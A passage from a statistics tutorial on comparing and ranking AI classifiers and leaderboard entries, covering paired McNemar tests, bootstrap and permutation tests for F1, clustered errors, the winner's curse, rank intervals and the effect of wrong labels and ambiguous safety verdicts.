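A p-value of 1 doesn't show how large A's advantage might be. For that, give each transcript a value of +1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right and 0 otherwise. The mean of these values is the accuracy difference, (8 − 7)/100 = 0.01. If W is the number of wins, L the number of losses and n the number of examples, its standard error is

SE = √{[(W + L)/n − ((W − L)/n)²]/n},

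which for A and B is √(0.1499/100) = 0.039. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.01 ± 0.076, or −0.07 to +0.09. If we ignored the pairing and combined the two separate standard errors, we would get √(0.0347² + 0.0357²) = 0.050.

Pairing helps more when the two entries tend to make the same errors. If A's and B's errors were unrelated but their accuracies unchanged, they would disagree on about 25 transcripts instead of 15. Miller expresses this overlap as the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 0.40 here. The gain is larger for near-copies, such as a model and its compressed version. In an example from Kübler and colleagues, the model is right about half the time and the two versions disagree on 10% of questions. Ignoring the pairing would then make the standard error about 2.2 times too large.

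*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of legal reasoning by language models, shows the benefit of paired testing on a very small set. The audit tested six models on the same 30 cases and recorded whether each model's verdict flipped under a swap test. The models' separate intervals overlapped substantially, but exact McNemar tests gave p < 0.05 for some pairs. Only one of the two comparisons that the paper relies on most remained significant after correction for the number of pairs tested.

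Suppose A's true lead is 0.01 and the detectors disagree about as often as they did here. Over repeated test sets of 100 transcripts, A would finish ahead about 55% of the time, tie 10% of the time and finish behind 35% of the time. With ties split evenly, A would come out ahead only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were equally good.

### Differences in F1

McNemar's test compares accuracy, so a leaderboard that ranks by F1 needs a different test. A more cautious detector that catches 36 of the 50 harmful transcripts and raises no false alarms has 86 right answers, the same as A, so McNemar's test gives p = 1. But its F1 is 72/86 = 0.837, 0.023 below A's.

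A p-value and a confidence interval can give different impressions of real data. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) reports a McNemar p-value of 0.51 for two models on one dataset, which looks like no evidence of a difference. But the 95% interval for their difference in F1 runs from −0.003 to +0.047, which barely includes zero.

Keller, Mariethoz and Bengio (2004), in *Significance Tests for Bizarre Measures in 2-Class Classification Tasks*, explain why there is no simple equivalent of McNemar's test for F1. F1 isn't an average over examples, so a difference between two F1 scores isn't one either. They propose a paired bootstrap instead. It needs the disagreements broken down by class, which gives eight possible outcomes per transcript. Suppose that for A and B they are:

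| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 harmful transcripts | 39 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 50 harmless transcripts | 39 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The *paired bootstrap* then works as follows:

1. List the 100 transcripts, each with its true label and both detectors' answers.
2. Draw 100 transcripts at random with replacement, always keeping the two answers to a transcript together.
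3. Compute both F1 scores on the new set and subtract B's from A's.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 9,999 differences, and take the 95% interval from them as for a single score.

The observed difference between A and B is 0.0085, with an interval of about −0.07 to +0.09. If the interval were entirely above zero, the data would favour A at the 95% level. But it contains zero and is wide enough to be compatible with either entry being clearly better.

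Like the bootstrap for a single score, this bootstrap assumes that transcripts are independent, and it becomes unreliable when only a few of them determine the result. It allows the two detectors' errors to be related, because step 2 preserves any relation between them.

A leads in slightly under 60% of the resamples here. Keller and colleagues tested whether such a share can be read as the chance of winning on a new test set. Using a news archive of about 800,000 documents, they compared two classifiers on about 7,900 of them, for three groups of topics, and then on 1,000 further test sets of the same size.

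| Topic group | Share of bootstrap resamples won by the leader | Share of further test sets won |
|---|---|---|
| X | 95.6% | 92.4% |
| Y | 54.2% | 69.1% |
| Z | 96.5% | 82.5% |

Three cases are too few to establish a bias, but an error of 14 points on a test set nearly 80 times the size of A and B's is a good reason for caution. Some error of this kind is unavoidable because resamples centre on the observed gap, so any luck in the original test set carries over into all of them.

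A *permutation test* gives a p-value for the F1 difference. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a framework for large-scale evaluations, recommends it for metrics that have no standard test. For A and B:

1. Record the size of the observed difference, 0.0085.
2. For each transcript, toss a coin, and if it lands heads, swap A's answer with B's.
3. Compute both F1 scores from the shuffled answers and take the difference.
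4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. The p-value is the share of these differences, ignoring their sign, that are at least as large as 0.0085.

Counting the shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one gives p = 0.92. Including ties is important on small test sets. Spark-LLM-Eval describes counting only larger differences, which would give 0.77 here because about 15% of the shuffles reproduce the observed difference exactly.

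The permutation test swaps the two detectors' answers, so its null hypothesis is that they are interchangeable on every transcript, which is stronger than equal F1. If two detectors have the same true F1 but one misses more attacks and the other raises more false alarms, the p-value is no longer exact. The test also doesn't produce an interval, so the bootstrap is the better default, and the permutation test is a useful check on it.

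Ready-made formulas for comparing F1 scores may not account for pairing. Hsu, Liu and Shyr (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, give exact tests and intervals for a difference in F1, but assume that the two classifiers' predictions are independent. They warn that correlated predictions can make the intervals inaccurate and the tests weaker. Treating A and B as independent would raise the delta-method standard error of their F1 difference from 0.039 to 0.053.

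### Examples that come in groups

All of these methods treat the 100 transcripts as independent, but related test cases, such as the four versions of each AgentHarm task, are not independent. Safety test sets often contain such groups because writing variants takes less work than writing new cases. Several questions about one scenario also form a group.

Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which add up the results within each group before measuring how much they vary. For a paired comparison, let d be +1, −1 or 0 for each example, as before. Subtract the overall mean from every d, and let S be the sum of the results within one group. Then

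SE = √(sum of S² over all groups)/n.

The same formula works for a single entry's accuracy if d is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose the 100 transcripts were 25 scenarios in four wordings each. If the 15 disagreements fell in 15 different scenarios, the formula would give a standard error of 0.039, the same as before. But suppose A won all four wordings of two scenarios, while B won all four wordings of a third and three wordings of a fourth. S is then 3.96, 3.96, −4.04 and −3.04 for those four scenarios and −0.04 for each of the other 21. The squares sum to 56.96, so the standard error is √56.96/100 = 0.075. The totals are still 8 to 7, but the standard error is almost twice as large because the disagreements are concentrated in four scenarios.

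Correcting for clustered questions can make the standard error much larger. Miller calculated standard errors with and without this correction for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The correction made the standard error 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, 1.9 times as large on MGSM (which asks the same questions in several languages) and 3.0 times as large on DROP, where 9,622 questions share 588 passages.

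Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary when test problems share templates. The paper drew many test sets from GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school mathematics problems made by filling templates with different names and numbers. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so on the 10-template sets they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

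A rule of thumb from survey sampling is to multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of examples per group and ρ is the correlation between examples in the same group. For GSM-Symbolic, ρ was about 0.74. If the four wordings of a safety prompt had the same correlation, the factor would be 3.2, and 100 prompts would give about the same precision as 31 independent ones. This is only an illustration, because jailbreak wordings may well be less alike than arithmetic templates.

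For F1, the bootstrap should draw whole scenarios, and the permutation test should swap all the answers for a scenario at once, so that grouped answers stay together. The plain McNemar test has no such adjustment. MameLoshnLM, for example, applies it to individual tokens (words or parts of words), and tokens from the same sentence are hardly independent, so its p-values may be too small.

These corrections need a reasonable number of groups. On Qiu's 10-template sets, a bootstrap over whole templates reached 85% coverage, far better than 51% but still short of 95%. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors also gave too little coverage on small test sets. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results and uses it to widen the ordinary interval, which restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for the mathematics scores on the sets built from few templates. A new safety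 benchmark usually has no earlier results from which to estimate ρ, so its organisers would do better to write more scenarios and fewer variants.

### Paired tests on a safety benchmark

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's method, Safety Game, picks a model's most helpful candidate answer within a risk limit. They tested it on the 221 questions of HHH with five language models and compared it with six other selection rules, making 30 paired comparisons. They published the wins and losses for all 30, which is rare and lets us calculate intervals for the differences. Four of the comparisons are below. "Likeliest answer" picks the answer the model is most likely to give, "rated correct" picks the one it rates most likely to be correct, and "self-contrastive" combines the two signals.

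| Model | Rival rule | Safety Game wins | Losses | p | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Rated correct | 23 | 38 | 0.07 | −13.7 to +0.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | Self-contrastive | 41 | 42 | 1.00 | −8.5 to +7.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Likeliest answer | 31 | 56 | 0.01 | −19.4 to −3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Likeliest answer | 100 | 43 | < 0.0001 | +15.7 to +35.8 |

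Only four of the 30 comparisons have p < 0.05, two in Safety Game's favour and two against it. If all the rules were equally good, we would expect one or two such results by chance. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh therefore do not claim strong superiority on HHH, a good practice that few papers follow. They rely instead on SafetyBench, where 11,435 questions give p < 0.0001 in almost every comparison.

In the second row, the two methods differ by one answer, as A and B do, and it is unclear which scored higher. In the paired counts, Safety Game has one fewer correct answer than the self-contrastive rule, but in the paper's accuracy table it is 0.9 points ahead, or about two answers.

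Nguyen and Tran-Thanh conclude that their method improves safety "without degrading helpfulness" on the smaller benchmarks, but the HHH results don't support that. In the first row, the interval includes a loss of almost 14 points and barely reaches zero. With a p-value of 0.07, the test didn't establish a loss, but it didn't rule one out either. With Llama-3.2-1B, the loss was statistically significant against two of the rules. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that the method underperforms on this model and blame poorly calibrated scores.

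### Yes or no, or how much

This misreading falls under a broader objection to significance tests, which is that they turn a matter of degree into a yes or no. If one transcript changes the split from 12 to 3 to 11 to 4, p rises from 0.035 to 0.12 and the verdict changes from "different" to "not significantly different". A leaderboard that applied the test as a strict rule would still let one transcript decide some results. Kübler and colleagues, who advocate these tests, concede that there is "no magical discontinuity" at the threshold and that a model which barely passes may still be slightly worse.

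It is best to report the confidence interval for the difference between two entries, with or without a p-value. Miller suggests a table that lists, for each pair of models, the difference, its standard error, the interval and the correlation between their scores. For A and B, the table would show a difference of +0.010, a standard error of 0.039, an interval of −0.07 to +0.09 and a correlation of 0.40. Chandrahas's library also prints an interval beside every p-value.

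Reporting an interval doesn't fully avoid reducing the comparison to a yes or no. Bowyer and colleagues point out that checking whether a 95% interval contains zero is equivalent to running the corresponding test at the 5% level, so a reader who checks only for zero learns no more than the test would show. They add that an interval and a test built on the same normal approximation both fail on small samples. The organizers of a contest with one first prize have to make a decision anyway. But an interval also shows how large the difference could be, so readers can see whether the entries are close or the measurement is too imprecise to tell.

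The interval for the difference can also show whether one entry is no worse than another. The tester should first decide how large a loss would be negligible, then check that the whole interval lies above that limit. If the limit is a loss of 0.02, the test can't show that either A or B is no worse than the other, because with 100 transcripts the interval includes a loss of at least 0.07 in each direction. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* comes closer to supporting such a claim on its other dataset, where the F1 interval runs from −0.010 to +0.050. It says that the first model "matches or exceeds" the second, which is fair if a loss of 0.01 doesn't matter.

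## Ranking a whole table of entries

Suppose twenty detectors all have the same true F1, and each measured score has A's standard error of 0.037. If their errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about 0.07 above the true F1, and the lowest about 0.07 below it. The leaderboard will show an average gap of about 0.14 between first and last place even though the detectors are equally good.

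These figures follow from the normal distribution. The largest of twenty independent draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 1.87 × 0.037 = 0.069. The excess grows slowly as more entries are added.

In practice the entries label the same examples, so they share part of their error, and only the unshared part can put one entry ahead of another. If every pair of scores has correlation r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). The scores of A and B have a correlation of 0.40. If every pair among twenty such detectors had that correlation, the excess would fall to 0.054.

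| Equally good entries | Average excess of the top score, independent errors | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.033 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.057 | 0.044 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.069 | 0.054 | 0.031 |
| 50 | 0.083 | 0.064 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 0.093 | 0.072 | 0.041 |

### The winner's curse

Any one entry's score is very nearly right on average over many test sets. But the score of an entry picked because it ranked first tends to be too high, since luck as well as ability helps an entry reach the top. This is called the *winner's curse*, after auctions for oil leases, where the highest bidder is often the company that most overestimated the amount of oil.

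If A's 0.860 were the highest score among twenty equally good detectors with correlations of 0.40, their common true score would probably be nearer 0.81. A's confidence interval doesn't allow for this, because the formula applies only to an entry chosen without regard to its score. With twenty equally good and independent entries, the winner's 95% normal interval contains the true score only about 60% of the time (0.975²⁰).

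Luck affects a ranking most when the entries are equally good. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) simulated two language models on 500 pass-or-fail tasks. When the true success rates were 50% and 50.5%, the winner's measured score exceeded its true rate by 1.2 percentage points on average, and the worse model won 43% of the time. With true rates of 50% and 60%, the average excess was less than 0.01 points, because the better model won almost regardless of luck.

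### Correcting for many comparisons

Twenty entries form 190 pairs. If all twenty are equally good and someone tests every pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is about 92%. Statisticians call this chance the *family-wise error rate*, and several standard corrections reduce it to 5%.

The simplest correction is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 190 pairs, p must be below 0.05/190 = 0.00026. On McNemar's exact test, this takes a lead of at least 13 right answers, compared with six for a single pair, and 13 is enough only if the leader wins all 13 disagreements.

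*Holm's method* is slightly less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/190, the next with 0.05/189 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Tukey's test* uses the distribution of the gap that chance alone would produce between the highest and lowest scores if all entries were equally good. If every pair of entries had the same standard error of difference as A and B (0.039), a gap would need to be about 0.08 to be significant in one planned comparison, and about 0.14 in Tukey's test for twenty entries.

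The number of comparisons to correct for depends on what the organisers decided to test before they saw the scores. Comparing nineteen entries with one baseline named in advance takes 19 tests, and a lead of 10 can be enough. If the organisers instead compare the leader with the other nineteen entries, the correction should cover all 190 pairs, because they identified the leader from the scores.

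When organisers do check how reliable a ranking is, they often compare only adjacent entries. In *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025) reported on a contest in which 43 teams marked the hallucinated parts of language models' answers. Each of the 14 languages had a test set of roughly 100 to 150 answers. For each team, the organisers resampled the answers 100,000 times and counted how often it stayed ahead of the team one place below. The winner stayed ahead in more than 95% of resamples in English and Catalan, but in only 65% in Arabic and 55% in Czech. In English, the teams in fifth to eleventh place scored within 0.02 of each other, and none of these seven beat the next team in the group in more than 61% of resamples.

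Vázquez and colleagues rightly conclude that the rankings are not stable. But comparing each team with its neighbour yields only a percentage, which doesn't show how far a team's rank could shift. The fifth team in English might plausibly be anywhere from fourth to twelfth.

### Which places an entry could hold

A *rank interval* is the range of places an entry could hold. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) builds one by counting the results of corrected pairwise tests. The best place an entry could hold is one more than the number of entries that are significantly better than it. The worst is the total number of entries minus the number that are significantly worse. If three of twenty entries are significantly better than A and nine are significantly worse, A's rank interval is 4 to 11. The other seven entries can't be placed above or below A with this test set.

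The same counting works with confidence intervals for score differences instead of p-values. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the order of two models resolved if the interval for their difference excludes zero. The R package *csranks* (2024) automates this and can also list the entries that might be among the best few.

A *marginal* 95% rank interval contains one named entry's true rank in 95% of test sets, while *simultaneous* 95% intervals contain every entry's true rank at once in 95% of them. An entrant who wants to know only their own position can use a marginal interval, which is narrower because it needs only 19 comparisons. A published leaderboard needs simultaneous intervals, since readers will look at whichever rows interest them. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*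 (2018) shows that Tukey's test provides them. Much of this theory grew out of hospital league tables, where a low rank can do real damage.

These intervals also assume that the organisers compute them once, after scoring every example. Checking the table repeatedly while results are still arriving increases the chance of a false separation. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) constructs intervals that remain valid at every check.

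### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails at ties

*An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against the simpler method of resampling the test set, re-ranking all the entries each time and seeing which places A takes. The resulting rank intervals are too short when entries are tied or nearly tied, which is when a reader most needs them.

Suppose two entries have the same true score, and one leads by 0.03 through luck. The resamples are drawn from the same test set, so that entry usually keeps its lead in them, whereas it would win only half the time on a new test set. A larger test set doesn't solve the problem, because lucky leads and the noise in the resamples both shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples.

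The *m-out-of-N bootstrap* draws only m examples, with m < N, so the noise in each resample is proportional to 1/√m. If m is small enough compared with N, this noise is much larger than the lucky leads, and tied entries change places freely between resamples. A real lead doesn't shrink as the test set grows, so it still shows up in the resamples as long as m is reasonably large.

### Resampling the whole leaderboard

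Xu and colleagues use this bootstrap both to correct the scores and to measure the uncertainty in the ranking. The method needs each entry's result on each task:

1. Make a table with a row for each of the N tasks and a column for each entry. Fill it with scores between 0 and 1.
2. Draw m rows at random with replacement, where m is N^0.9 rounded down. That gives 63 rows for 100 tasks and 268 for 500. As in the paired bootstrap, each row stays whole.
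3. Score all the entries on the m rows and rank them again.
4. For each place, find the entry that holds it in the new ranking. Subtract that entry's score on all N tasks from its score on the resample.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 5,000 times, average the differences for each place and multiply by √(m/N), because m tasks give noisier scores than N. The result is the correction for that place. Subtract it from the score of the entry that holds the place on the real leaderboard.
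6. Using the same resamples, count how often each entry took each place. These shares form the *rank probability matrix*, with a row for each entry and a column for each place. Entries that tie in a resample split the places equally.
7. For each entry, cut off the most favourable 10% and the least favourable 10% of its places. What remains is its 80% rank interval.
8. Go down the leaderboard from the top. An entry joins the current tier if its interval and those of all the entries already in the tier have at least one place in common. Otherwise it starts a new tier.

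Step 8 requires the entries in a tier to have a place in common because overlap alone can form a chain. If first place overlaps with second, second with third, and so on, the whole table can become one tier. The correction in step 5 applies to a place, regardless of which entry holds it, and Xu and colleagues do not change the order of the leaderboard.

They applied the method to a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 software tasks. Two entries tied for first at 79.2%. The correction lowered both to 78.3%, and each had a rank interval of 1 to 6. Each finished first in about 30% of the resamples, compared with 26% for the third-place entry. The first tier had 13 entries. The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

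The m-out-of-N bootstrap reduces the problem with ties but does not remove it, especially on small sets. The winner of a resample depends on luck in both the original test set and the resampling, but the correction measures only the luck in the resampling. For exactly tied entries, under the normal approximation, the correction recovers on average 1/√(1 + m/N) of the winner's excess. That is 71% for the ordinary bootstrap, where m = N, and 78% for 63 draws out of 100. The proofs in the paper rely on m/N approaching zero, but in the second case it is 0.63.

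A smaller m would correct more of the winner's excess, but it would also subtract too much when there is little excess to correct. In the simulation with success rates of 50% and 60%, the winner had almost no excess, yet the method subtracted 0.18 points with m = 268 and 0.82 points when Xu and colleagues reduced m to N^0.6, about 41 tasks. In wider simulations, the best m was small when all the entries were tied and large when they were far apart. They chose N^0.9 because it was never far from the best unless every entry was tied.

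### How well the correction works

To test the correction on real data, Xu and colleagues split each of 14 benchmarks into random halves 200 times. They ranked the entries and computed the corrections on one half, then rescored the entries on the other. Before correction, the first-place entry scored 2.38 points too high on average across the benchmarks. After correction, the average error was 0.73 points. For second to fifth place, the error fell by about half.

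The correction was less accurate on the smallest benchmarks than it was overall. Two of the 14 benchmarks have only 50 tasks, so each half had 25. On Tau2 Airline, which tests customer-service agents, the winner's excess was 4.35 points and the correction subtracted 5.94, which was too much. On the instruction-following part of LiveBench, the excess was 7.83 points and the correction subtracted only 4.61. In both cases, the error was still smaller than it would have been without the correction.

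Xu and colleagues also simulated 100 leaderboards resembling SWE-bench Verified, with known true scores. On average, the winner's measured score exceeded its true score by 1.41 points before the correction and 0.21 points after it, compared with 0.46 points after the ordinary bootstrap. The typical error in the winner's score, in either direction, fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because the correction doesn't remove ordinary sampling error.

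### Fourteen leaderboards

On the full benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of the 14. Twelve of the benchmarks had more than one entry in the first tier. None of the 14 is a safety benchmark, but several are about the same size as one. The table shows the six with fewer than 150 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified for comparison.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | After correction | First tier, 80% intervals | First tier, 95% intervals |
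|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 | 7 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 | 30 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2 | 82.0 | 5 | 6 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 | 3 |
| LiveBench coding | 128 | 81 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 2 | 5 |
| LiveBench language | 140 | 81 | 69.8 | 67.9 | 4 | 7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 | 24 |

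The two 50-task benchmarks have the largest corrections, 3.07 points for Tau2 Airline and 3.86 for LiveBench instruction following. Each task is worth two points on both benchmarks, so the corrections equal between one and a half and two tasks. Five of the seven Airline entries share the first tier. With 95% intervals all seven do, which means the results don't support ranking any entry above another.

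A small test set can sometimes separate the leader from the other entries. The Telecom leader scored 98% on 114 tasks and is alone in the first tier at the 80% level. But those tasks cover only three categories of customer problem. When Xu and colleagues allowed results within each category to vary together, the correction grew from 0.18 to 1.05 points, and the share of resamples in which the leader came first fell from 94% to 76%. Three categories are too few for a reliable estimate, but the lead is clearly less secure than it looks.

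Tiers also depend on the width of the intervals, and 80% is a lenient default. Xu and colleagues describe their intervals as summaries of the resampled rankings, and don't claim that they cover all the true ranks simultaneously. Intervals based on corrected pairwise tests do give that guarantee, but they will usually put even more entries in the first tier. The theory covers only scores that are averages over tasks, such as accuracy. An organiser could compute F1 on each resample instead, but the paper doesn't prove or test that version.

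### Critical-difference diagrams

Machine learning papers often show tiers in a *critical-difference diagram*, a format that the computer scientist Janez Demšar introduced in 2006. The analyst ranks the entries separately on every test case and averages each entry's ranks. The diagram places the entries along a line by average rank, and a bar joins those whose averages are too close to separate. In the standard version, two entries separate if their average ranks differ by more than

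q√(k(k + 1)/(6n)),

where k is the number of entries, n is the number of test cases, and q comes from the same distribution as Tukey's test. For 14 entries at the 5% level, q is 3.35.

*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) uses such a diagram for a European Space Agency competition with 217 teams. The organisers had tampered with models that forecast spacecraft readings, so that each model repeated a particular pattern, the trigger, in its forecast when the trigger appeared in its input. The teams had to reconstruct the triggers, and the final ranking used each team's average error on 30 of them. The winner's error was 0.044, the second team's 0.051 and the fifth team's 0.080.

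In the diagram for the best 14 teams, the top five all differ significantly from one another, so Kotowski and colleagues regard their order as beyond dispute. The teams in sixth to twelfth place do not all differ significantly from one another, and their order in the diagram does not match their order on the leaderboard.

That is too confident, because the diagram counts every value as a separate test case. Each of the 30 triggers consists of 75 time steps on three channels, which makes 6,750 values in total. But a team that misreads a trigger will get many of its 225 values wrong together. The third-placed team, for example, missed one trigger entirely and greatly underestimated the size of another. The number of independent cases is therefore much closer to 30.

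The formula requires a difference of only 0.24 in average rank with n = 6,750, but 3.6 with n = 30. Average ranks among 14 teams can't differ by more than 13, so five teams could not all be 3.6 apart. A more sensitive paired test on the 30 triggers might still separate some of these teams, and the winner produced the best reconstruction for 12 of the 30. The diagram as published can't show which of the top five would keep their places on new triggers.

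### A ranking that holds on small samples

The order in Hu's Safety-Flag is stable at 100 items per source benchmark and rarely changes at 50. Hu 200 times drew 50 of the roughly 200 items in each of the seven source benchmarks, and ranked five content moderators by macro-F1 on each draw. The order matched the full set's in 92% of the draws. Leaving out any one of the seven benchmarks didn't change the order, so no single source was responsible for it.

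This is possible because the items are pooled and most of the gaps between moderators are wide. Each draw still has 350 items in all, so the difference between two moderators has a standard error of about 0.03. Only the top two, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, are close enough to change places at all often. They are 0.031 apart, and the next-smallest gap is 0.060. With a test set of 100 items in total, those two would finish in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

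The check is also easier to pass than one on a fresh test set, because the draws come from the same 1,400 items as the full ranking. At 100 items per benchmark, each draw contains half of the full set, so the variance of the difference between their scores is only half what it would be between a new sample of that size and the population.

The result applies only to the five ranked moderators. Hu also scored several other models but left them out of the ranking, partly because they ran under different conditions. The best three, Qwen2.5-32B, gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-4.1-mini, had macro-F1 scores of 0.863, 0.853 and 0.843, all higher than Gemma's 0.824. Adjacent scores among these three differ by 0.010, which is at most about one standard error even on all 1,400 items, so if the ranking had included these models, the order of its top three would have been uncertain.

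## Allowing for wrong labels, unreliable graders and repeated runs

All the intervals and tests so far assume that the labels are correct, but a single wrong label could reverse A's lead over B. Suppose that one transcript labelled "harmless", which B flagged and A didn't, is really harmful. After the label is corrected, A has 43 true positives, 7 false alarms and 8 misses, for an F1 of 86/101 = 0.851. B has 44, 7 and 7, for an F1 of 88/102 = 0.863. B now leads by 0.011, a larger margin than A had before.

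A alone was right on eight transcripts, and correcting a wrong label on any one of them would put B ahead. Correcting a wrong label on one of the seven that only B got right would widen A's lead. If each label independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, correcting all the wrong labels would put B ahead in accuracy about a quarter of the time. The actual risk is probably higher, because transcripts on which two detectors disagree tend to be hard for labellers too.

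### Random and systematic label errors

Random label errors are equally likely whatever the entries answered. If a share e of the labels is wrong in this way, an entry with true accuracy θ scores on average

θ(1 − e) + (1 − θ)e = e + (1 − 2e)θ.

If a fraction e of the labels is flipped at random, the gap between any two entries shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, but their order stays the same. With 5% of labels wrong, a true gap of 0.10 looks like 0.09. Wrong labels don't change the detectors' outputs, so two detectors still disagree on the same number of examples, and the noise doesn't shrink with the gap. Detecting the difference then takes about 1/0.9² = 1.23 times as many examples.

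Systematic errors are worse, since they favour entries that make the same mistakes as the labellers. Suppose the labellers marked five politely worded threats as harmless. A detector that catches all five is scored as raising five false alarms, while one that misses them all is scored as right five times. The measured gap between the two is then off by ten transcripts, or 0.10 in accuracy. A larger test set from the same labellers would contain the same proportion of these errors. Contests are especially prone to this problem, because entrants usually train on labels from the people who labelled the test set, and a good enough model will learn those people's mistakes.

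### A leaderboard with a third of its labels wrong

Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, examined label errors on BIRD, a benchmark for systems that turn plain English questions into database queries. BIRD counts an answer as right if it returns the same result as a reference query, so a faulty reference penalises correct systems. The team checked 200 random tasks by hand and found that 68 (34%) were faulty. The expert revision that BIRD's maintainers released in November 2025 still contained 47 of the 68 errors.

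To audit the rest, SALUS has four language models write their own query for each task and looks for signs that the reference is wrong, such as several models agreeing on a different result. It learns which model to trust on which type of query. From its output, Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 37% of the 1,534 reference queries in the revised development set are wrong, with an interval of 30% to 43%. Other audits of BIRD and a similar benchmark found error rates from 7% to over 50%, partly because their definitions of an error differed.

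They then asked how large a lead must be to survive label corrections. Correcting one reference can move the gap between two systems by at most two questions, when one system loses a point and the other gains one. If correcting each of the roughly 564 faulty references moved the gap by two questions in a random direction, the gap would have a standard deviation of 2√564/1,534, or 3.1 percentage points. A lead would need to exceed 1.645 times that, or 5.09 points, for 95% confidence. By this standard, the top system can't be separated from the next 20.

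Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case. Many corrections would change both systems' scores equally or change neither. If only a fifth of them moved the gap by two questions, the threshold would fall to about 2.3 points. But the top systems are only 1 to 3 points apart, so many of their rankings would still be in doubt, even before accounting for sampling error.

BIRD also ranks systems on a hidden test set whose labels outsiders can't inspect. *Kendall's tau* measures the agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the top 30 systems on the hidden set, tau between the two rankings is 0.664. Zhou and colleagues calculate that a clean, independent test set would give only 0.41. They suggest that the two sets share annotation faults, so a system that gains by matching faulty references on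 one also gains on the other. They also allow for other explanations, including an overestimate of the noise.

The overestimate alone could explain a good part of the difference, because the 0.41 was calculated from the worst-case figure. The calculation also discounts unreliable pairs twice. It starts from each pair's actual order on the hidden set, which already reflects any noise, and then multiplies by a weight for how reliable the pair's development gap is. If every weight were 0.64, a clean test set would on average give a tau of 0.64, while the formula would return 0.64² = 0.41. With unequal weights, the right prediction lies between the two. Shared faults are plausible when a third of the visible references are wrong, but the tau comparison is weak evidence for them.

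### Verdicts that are neither safe nor harmful

Some cases have no clear label at all. Shaik and colleagues studied this with their 26 small language models, whose responses were often too garbled or irrelevant to count as either harmful or a refusal. The graders gave harmful responses 0, safe ones 1 and ambiguous ones 0.5, and a model's score was the average. The ranking then depends on what 0.5 is taken to mean, as three of the models show on HarmBench:

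| Model | Harmful | Ambiguous | Safe | Score if ambiguous = 0 | Score if 0.5 | Score if 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1% | 86% | 13% | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22% | 18% | 59% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Danube2 1.8B | 51% | 34% | 14% | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, counts as either far safer or far less safe than Llama, depending on how the grading treats responses that mostly show it didn't understand the request.

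Shaik and colleagues re-ranked the models with ambiguous verdicts counted as 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, or left out. They had verdicts from both GPT-4o and a large Llama model for 16 of the models. On HarmBench, a model's best and worst ranks differed by an average of 7.4 places with GPT-4o's verdicts and 4.5 with Llama's. On Simple Safety Tests, the averages were 0.8 and 1.2, because only 3% to 6% of verdicts were ambiguous, compared with about half on HarmBench. The rankings also changed a lot on AIR-Bench and SALAD-Bench, a set of over 21,000 safety prompts.

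They also propose an adjusted score, which multiplies the average by the share of verdicts that are not ambiguous. Ranking by this score instead of the plain average moves some of the 26 models by as many as 14 places on HarmBench, 16 on AIR-Bench and 17 on SALAD-Bench. The SALAD-Bench figure partly reflects the cut-offs they had to choose for "ambiguous", because that benchmark's grader gives a probability of harm. The adjusted score is a useful warning sign but a poor basis for a ranking. On HarmBench it lifts Danube2 by 14 places, even though Danube2 gave harmful responses more often than any other model.

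The ranking can stay stable under these treatments even when the graders disagree. Two graders gave opposite labels, one "harmful" and the other "safe", to 11% of responses on Simple Safety Tests and 4% on HarmBench. Each grader chose "harmful" in about half of these cases, so the disagreements mostly cancelled out in the totals.

### Correcting for a model grader

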